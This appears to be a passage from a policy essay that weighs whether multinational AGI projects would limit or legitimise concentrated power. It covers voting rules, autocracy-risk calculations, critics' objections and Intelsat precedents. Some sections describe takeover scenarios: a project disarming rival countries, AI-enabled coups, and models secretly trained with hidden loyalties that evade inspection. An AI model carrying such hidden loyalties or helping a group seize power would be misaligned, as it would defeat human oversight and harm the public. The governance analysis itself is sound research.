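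Political support for spending has also grown. At the Paris conference where EFAI was launched, von der Leyen argued for investment "where the risks of dependency are the greatest", citing the restrictions that the United States and China had placed on advanced technology over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). But the largest computing project announced there was a private one, in which the French company Mistral and ASML will build capacity for advanced models.

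A sceptic would say that governments pool computers only when each gets its own share back. EuroHPC's formula gives every country the computing hours it has paid for. The gigafactories will bring jobs and prestige to particular regions, and the call for bids lets countries compete to host them. EFAI's founders announced the laboratory before agreeing what each would contribute, and a contribution of computing hours is easier to withdraw than one of jointly owned machines. The countries involved already share a court, a budget and a parliament, whereas Japan, Canada and the Netherlands would start with far fewer shared institutions.

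On the present evidence, the sceptics are right about frontier training. European governments have shown that they will share time on research machines in proportion to what they pay, but none has yet put a cluster large enough to train a frontier model under the control of a joint body. The optimists may still be right about what comes next, and two sets of documents due in 2027 will help to show whether they are. The agreement on EFAI's compute could bind each founder to supply a stated number of hours for five years, or let it decide again each year. The gigafactory contracts could reserve a large block of chips at one site for a joint laboratory, which would give the governments the beginnings of a consortium. They could also do no more than entitle researchers to apply for spare hours, in which case Europe will only have paid to enlarge its existing cloud-computing industry.

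## Whether a joint project would limit concentrated power or legitimize it

If governments pooled enough compute to lead the field, whoever controlled their joint project could become extremely powerful. MacAskill tentatively favours such a project, but his assessment of this danger depends on the alternative. The plan he wrote for Forethought lists tighter limits on any single country as an advantage over a project run by the US government alone, and "concentration and abuse of power" as a drawback compared with regulated private companies. Much of the disagreement about consortia and power depends on which of these two alternatives people compare them with.

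### How a laboratory could turn into a government

*AGI and World Government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, Forethought, 2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world. The project's developers would have to decide whose wishes the AGI should follow when people disagree. AI companies already write such rules in a document that some of them call a constitution. The most obvious rule would give the project's governing board the last word, including on changes to the document. The board would then control every copy of the AGI and every later system that those copies helped to build.

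In an intelligence explosion, those later systems could soon be far more capable than humans. MacAskill and Hadshar speculate that the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. It could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to. They present this as one possibility among several, depending on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and whether the project can manage without outside help.

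The risk that a project becomes a world government depends on who owns it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government has far more force, can watch what it does and can take it over. A project run by one government would be harder to stop, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it gave them the model weights. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that this pressure would work less well against a consortium. A consortium would be stronger than a single country, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

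A joint project would weaken the checks that outsiders can apply, so its members would have to make up for this by checking one another.

### Would the members restrain one another?

MacAskill gives two reasons to think a joint project would limit concentrated power. Each government would fear that the others might use the project against it, so it would insist on safeguards before joining. And leaders who want to rule as autocrats are fairly unusual in democracies, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to be one than a leader picked at random.

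A footnote in MacAskill and Hadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), the version of the note on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts rough numbers on this. Suppose that each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, the chance that its leader tries to make it autocratic is 20%. If *n* countries would have to cooperate to do so, the chance is:

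0.2ⁿ

With four countries, that is 0.16%.

The voting rules determine *n*. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, so for ordinary decisions *n* is one and the other members add no protection. The argument about the median leader has the same weakness. It works if votes are roughly equal, but the leader of a country with 52% of them always casts the median vote.

The allies' protection covers only major decisions, for which the plan's summary also requires the consent of six of the nine founders. An American president with authoritarian aims would need the consent of five of the eight allies. The chance of this is about 0.2%, which is still very low but much higher than the 0.006% that the formula gives for six particular countries, because any five allies would be enough.

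The formula also assumes that each country's politics is independent of the others'. In practice, voters in allied democracies often react to the same wars, recessions and online movements. Suppose that an authoritarian wave occurs one-tenth of the time and raises each leader's chance of having such impulses to 65%, while at other times the chance is 15%. The average is still 20%, but the risk that several leaders cooperate is much higher:

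| Who would have to cooperate | Chance if leaders are independent | Chance with occasional waves |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 20% | 20% |
| Four particular countries | 0.16% | 1.8% |
| The United States and any five of its eight allies | 0.2% | 4.6% |

In this example, requiring six founders still makes an autocratic takeover about four times less likely than leaving the decision to the US government. If the leaders were independent, it would be almost a hundred times less likely. MacAskill and Hadshar call their model very simplified, and these figures are only as reliable as the 20% estimate they start from. But they support a narrower version of the claim, that a coalition reduces the risk on decisions where its members have a real vote.

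MacAskill and Hadshar use another calculation to argue that a coalition of democracies would be nearly as good as a project governed by the whole world. They want decision-makers with many different moral views, so they compare how many people each arrangement would represent. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

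By the same measure, the step from an American project to an allied one looks even smaller. The United States has about 340 million people and the nine founders together have about 760 million, a gain of roughly a third of an order of magnitude. Diversity measured this way is hardly a reason to prefer the coalition to a democratic American project, so the case for the coalition has to depend almost entirely on the lower risk of autocracy.

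They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the eight countries they consider most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%. This gives some support to starting with those eight. But the survey measured citizens' opinions, which may differ from how their governments would vote on a board, and 31% is still a large minority in countries that are supposed to prevent a dictatorship.

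### What a monopoly takes away

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes instead that merging the Western projects is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. It compares a single Western project with several competing ones and assumes close ties to the US government, so only part of its argument applies to a consortium of many governments.

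A single joint project would weaken the checks that rival laboratories provide. A rival employs people who can recognise a rigged model, and it gains customers by exposing one. Competition also forces the leader to sell good models cheaply, because a company that kept its best system to itself would lose business. With only one project, few outsiders would have the skill to check its work, and the project could keep its strongest models for its own staff. The rest of the world would then have weaker AI and be less able to resist it.

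The note's argument about government applies to a consortium only if one member dominates it. According to the note, one project would work more closely with the White House than several could, because the United States has only one president, with limited time. The company and the government would then be less able to check each other. In a consortium, the other members' governments could provide some of the lost oversight, provided they knew what was happening inside the project.

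Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why inside knowledge matters. People who try to seize power normally need soldiers and officials to obey them, and many may refuse. AI systems could replace those soldiers and officials. The report describes three dangers: AI workers openly loyal to one leader, AI systems that their developers trained to have a hidden loyalty, and a small group with exclusive access to powerful AI abilities.

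A multinational board could deal with open loyalty fairly easily. MacAskill's draft treaty suggests that the model's constitution forbid loyalty to any single country or person, with the details settled by a two-thirds vote. Hidden loyalty is harder to deal with, because a few engineers could train the model to ignore even a perfect constitution. To catch them, each founder would need its own experts to inspect the training data, the code and unfinished copies of the model. The draft gives no founder a right to do this. It hands development to one or more contractors, so the allies would depend on a probably American company to report a plot that might involve its own staff or government.

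The 2024 note suggests several ways to make a single project less dangerous. The project might do only the pre-training and safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The pooled pre-training that Abecassis and colleagues propose would divide the work similarly. A charter could also limit the project's right to earn money, lobby politicians or invest in the media.

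The note itself argues that these measures are weaker than competition, because a monopoly that breaks its promise to share loses very little, while a company that refuses to sell its product loses customers. Forethought had not seen a plan robust enough to stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once the project had become very powerful.

MacAskill accepts the monopoly because he thinks that developers without a rival close behind could pause for a few months at the most dangerous stage. The 2024 note argues that governments could instead slow the race by regulating companies, and that competition sometimes improves safety because companies want to look more responsible than their rivals. Neither side can show how large these effects would be. The choice depends on whether someone fears a rushed company more than an unchecked project, and on how well they expect governments to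 regulate.

### Consent to American control

A treaty could also make control look shared when one country holds most of it. MacAskill openly states that his plan would allow the United States to "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly it largely controls. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries influence over a fairly small number of decisions while "letting the US call the shots day to day". Forethought considers this a strength because it would make Washington more likely to agree and the project less bureaucratic.

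Signing would have drawbacks for the allies beyond losing ordinary votes. The Dutch government can now threaten to withhold ASML's machines, but if a treaty guaranteed the project those machines, carrying out the threat would break international law. Each ally would also have promised to stop its own companies from training frontier models. When a country outside the project objected to an American decision, the US president could reply that eight other democracies had agreed to the rules, even if all eight had voted against that decision.

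Sastry and colleagues, in their paper on computing power, argue that an international project would raise fewer concerns about its legitimacy if it represented many countries. The nine founding countries of the Intelsat version have about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill defends so narrow a group in a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the forum copy of the plan. His defence assumes that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence.

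Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to have a broad membership partly so that people see it "as a global effort for humanity's benefit". They would achieve this mainly by sharing what the laboratory produces. But receiving a new cancer drug from MAGIC would give a country no say over what MAGIC trains next. The paper discusses theft, leaks and accidents at length, but not what would stop the laboratory's own leaders from abusing their monopoly.

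The best defence of such treaties is still that allies are better off with a small say than with none. Their votes on the model's loyalties and on when to deploy it could matter a great deal if the negotiators add the missing rule about six founders to the treaty.

The founders could also reduce the risk of appearing to endorse decisions they opposed. The treaty could require the board to publish every vote and each government's reasons, with a short delay for sensitive matters. Voters in Seoul or Berlin could then see whether their government had supported a decision, and whether the allies ever won a vote.

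### Who has made the charge

Few people have publicly accused a particular consortium of legitimising centralised control, and the clearest objections come from comments on internet forums.

Ebenezer Dukakis, one of two readers who directly criticised *AGI and World Government*, questioned its argument for fixed voting shares. MacAskill and Hadshar want to fix them because a country might otherwise gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Dukakis replied that factions inside a democracy could do the same. People also often agree more with foreigners who share their politics than with their compatriots, so one movement might win power in several member countries and control the project through them. Dukakis warned of a "single point of failure" and wanted institutions that could survive many failures at once. His objection seems serious given the calculation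 with authoritarian waves, although the coalition still does better in it than one country alone.

The other reader, damc4, thought a government with AGI would probably use it for "a subset of the people in government", much as a company would use it for its leaders. Damc4 argued that democracies have worked to some extent but have never been tested when officials could seize so much power so quickly. Damc4 also asked, "Who specifically would decide what the goal of AI is?" Neither MacAskill nor Hadshar replied in the thread, although they concede in a footnote to their note that governments have fewer checks on them than companies do.

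Damc4 would prefer governments to organise training across many small computers with many owners. No other direct critic of the note comes as close to defending open development. Damc4 concedes that this may not be possible yet, and slow connections between distant machines are a large obstacle. Spreading out the machines would also leave part of damc4's own question unanswered, because someone would still have to write the training code and choose the goal. Publishing finished models is another option, but damc4 notes that users would need a way to check them for hidden loyalties.

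Forethought has some sympathy with this view. In reply to a different reader's comment on the Intelsat paper, it wrote that some forms of diffusion "might be actively good" because they would make power less concentrated.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complains more generally that too many plans give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that it will use that power wisely. His example is OpenAI's board, which had just tried to dismiss the company's chief executive without explaining why. He fears that if 500 employees can serve more than a hundred million customers, a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, could use similar technology to control a whole country. Past tyrants could not watch everyone, but AI might make that possible.

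Much of Buterin's complaint applies to MAGIC, which Hausenloy and colleagues had proposed the month before, though he does not direct it at MAGIC. The secrecy rules that protect MAGIC's weights from theft could also stop one of its scientists from warning the public about a plot.

| Proposal | Critic | Objection | Did the critic target this proposal? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Ebenezer Dukakis | A single point of failure | Yes, through its supporting note | None in the thread |
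| Intelsat for AGI | damc4 | AGI would serve some of the people in government | Yes, through its supporting note | None in the thread |
| Bostrom's open investment | A reader on LessWrong | It legitimises a windfall for founders and early investors | Yes | Governments could tax the windfall |
| Belfield's partnership, Brundage's joint project | Forethought, in 2024 | One Western project would concentrate power | No, a general argument | No direct reply apparent |
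| MAGIC | Buterin | Extreme and opaque power for a few people | No, a general worry | No direct reply apparent |
| Centre for Future Generations, Abecassis and colleagues | None apparent | None | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| MIRI's agreement | None apparent | None | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Of these critics, only Bostrom's reader framed the objection in terms of legitimacy, and that objection was about money. The reader who opposed MAGIC's exemption from the compute limit worried that the AI would escape, regardless of who owned it. Critics of the European and middle-power laboratories have mainly questioned their cost and their chances of catching up. These laboratories are also less open to the charge of legitimizing concentrated power, because private developers could still compete with them.

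Writers from the countries the Intelsat plan leaves out do not appear to have published a detailed reply. India, Brazil and Nigeria would have to give up large training runs or lose all AI-related trade, and could vote only if they bought shares. Until people from such countries respond, the founders' claim that sharing the benefits could make the arrangement acceptable remains a guess.

### A majority that favours its own companies

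A bare majority could abuse a joint project by delaying rivals' training runs, a much more ordinary abuse than a coup. Suppose MacAskill's draft treaty is in force and two companies, one in Texas and one in Seoul, apply to train models with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the limit. The board approves the American application within a week but keeps asking the Korean company for more safety tests for a year, without ever refusing its application. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, the Korean run will be a quarter of the size of its newest competitors by the time it starts.

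The United States could approve the Texan run and hold up the Korean one alone, since the draft apparently lets a simple majority decide on outside runs. Requiring two-thirds of the votes for approval would stop Washington from approving the Texan run alone, but it could still hold up the Korean one, since no run could reach two-thirds without the American votes. A supermajority makes it harder to approve a reckless run, but it also makes it easier to refuse a run unfairly. The 1964 Intelsat rule had the same weakness, because it always required the American votes as well as some of the allies'.

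The allies would need a different kind of rule. The treaty could require the board to apply the same published tests to every company and decide within a fixed period, for example sixty days. If the board missed the deadline, an independent panel would decide. The run should not be approved automatically, because it might be dangerous. The treaty could also require the board to decide on comparable applications in a single vote, so that a majority could approve its own company's run only by approving the foreign company's run too. The majority might argue that the two runs were not comparable, and the panel would have to settle that too.

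Under Belfield's plan, the two companies would each apply to their own national regulator, so American officials could not stall the Korean application. They might still favour the American side through hardware, because the allied partnership could buy the newest chips first and the US government would probably make the partnership's main decisions. MAGIC would accept neither application, but its members could still favour their own industries when deciding what the laboratory should work on, and the paper proposes no rule against this.

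The Centre for Future Generations' proposal offers the best protection against concentrated power. Politicians would have no part in programme funding, and weighted supermajorities would make it hard for one country to dominate. However, several large investors acting together could still appoint an Executive Director who shared their preferences.

The Coal and Steel Community had the strongest legal protection. Its treaty banned discrimination between producers, and its Court was willing to overrule the High Authority. In its first judgment, in December 1954, the Court sided with France and annulled part of a High Authority decision on steel prices. But the judgment came about eleven months after the decision, and a delay that long would harm the Korean company nearly as much as the board's questions would. A court could act faster by suspending the American run until the board had decided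 both cases, so that the majority would lose time by stalling.

Intelsat provides more direct evidence of how a dominant member behaves. American companies led the construction of its first five generations of satellites. The United States had the votes to insist on this at first, but Intelsat ordered the fifth generation from a Ford subsidiary in 1976, three years after the permanent agreement capped American votes at 40%. European and Japanese companies built some of the parts. This suggests that taking away a country's majority may do little for foreign companies while that country still leads the technology. The record does not prove favouritism, because American manufacturers had the most experience.

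A large shareholder in the World Bank may not need a majority of the votes to have influence. The United States has roughly a sixth of them. In 2009 Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found that countries received more World Bank projects while they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A likely explanation is that the Bank's major shareholders wanted those countries' support at the UN. If so, these shareholders influenced which projects went ahead without winning an open vote, and a rule about majorities would not have stopped them.

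A dispute over satellite launches in the 1970s is closest to the case of the two companies. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, the Franco-German satellite of 1974, on condition that its owners used it for experiments and did not sell a commercial service that competed with Intelsat. The United States could impose this condition without a vote at Intelsat because it controlled the rockets. The condition helped persuade European governments to pay for the Ariane rocket, after which the United States could no longer decide which European satellites reached orbit.

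Members of an AGI project would have promised not to build their own alternative, as Europe did with the Ariane rocket, because the treaty would forbid frontier training outside the project. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a country can leave a treaty without one only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the country must give at least twelve months' notice. The founders could instead agree that a member whose company had waited more than six months for a fair decision could license the training run itself. That would give the majority a strong reason to decide fairly, but it would also weaken the monopoly that MacAskill is counting on to slow AI development.
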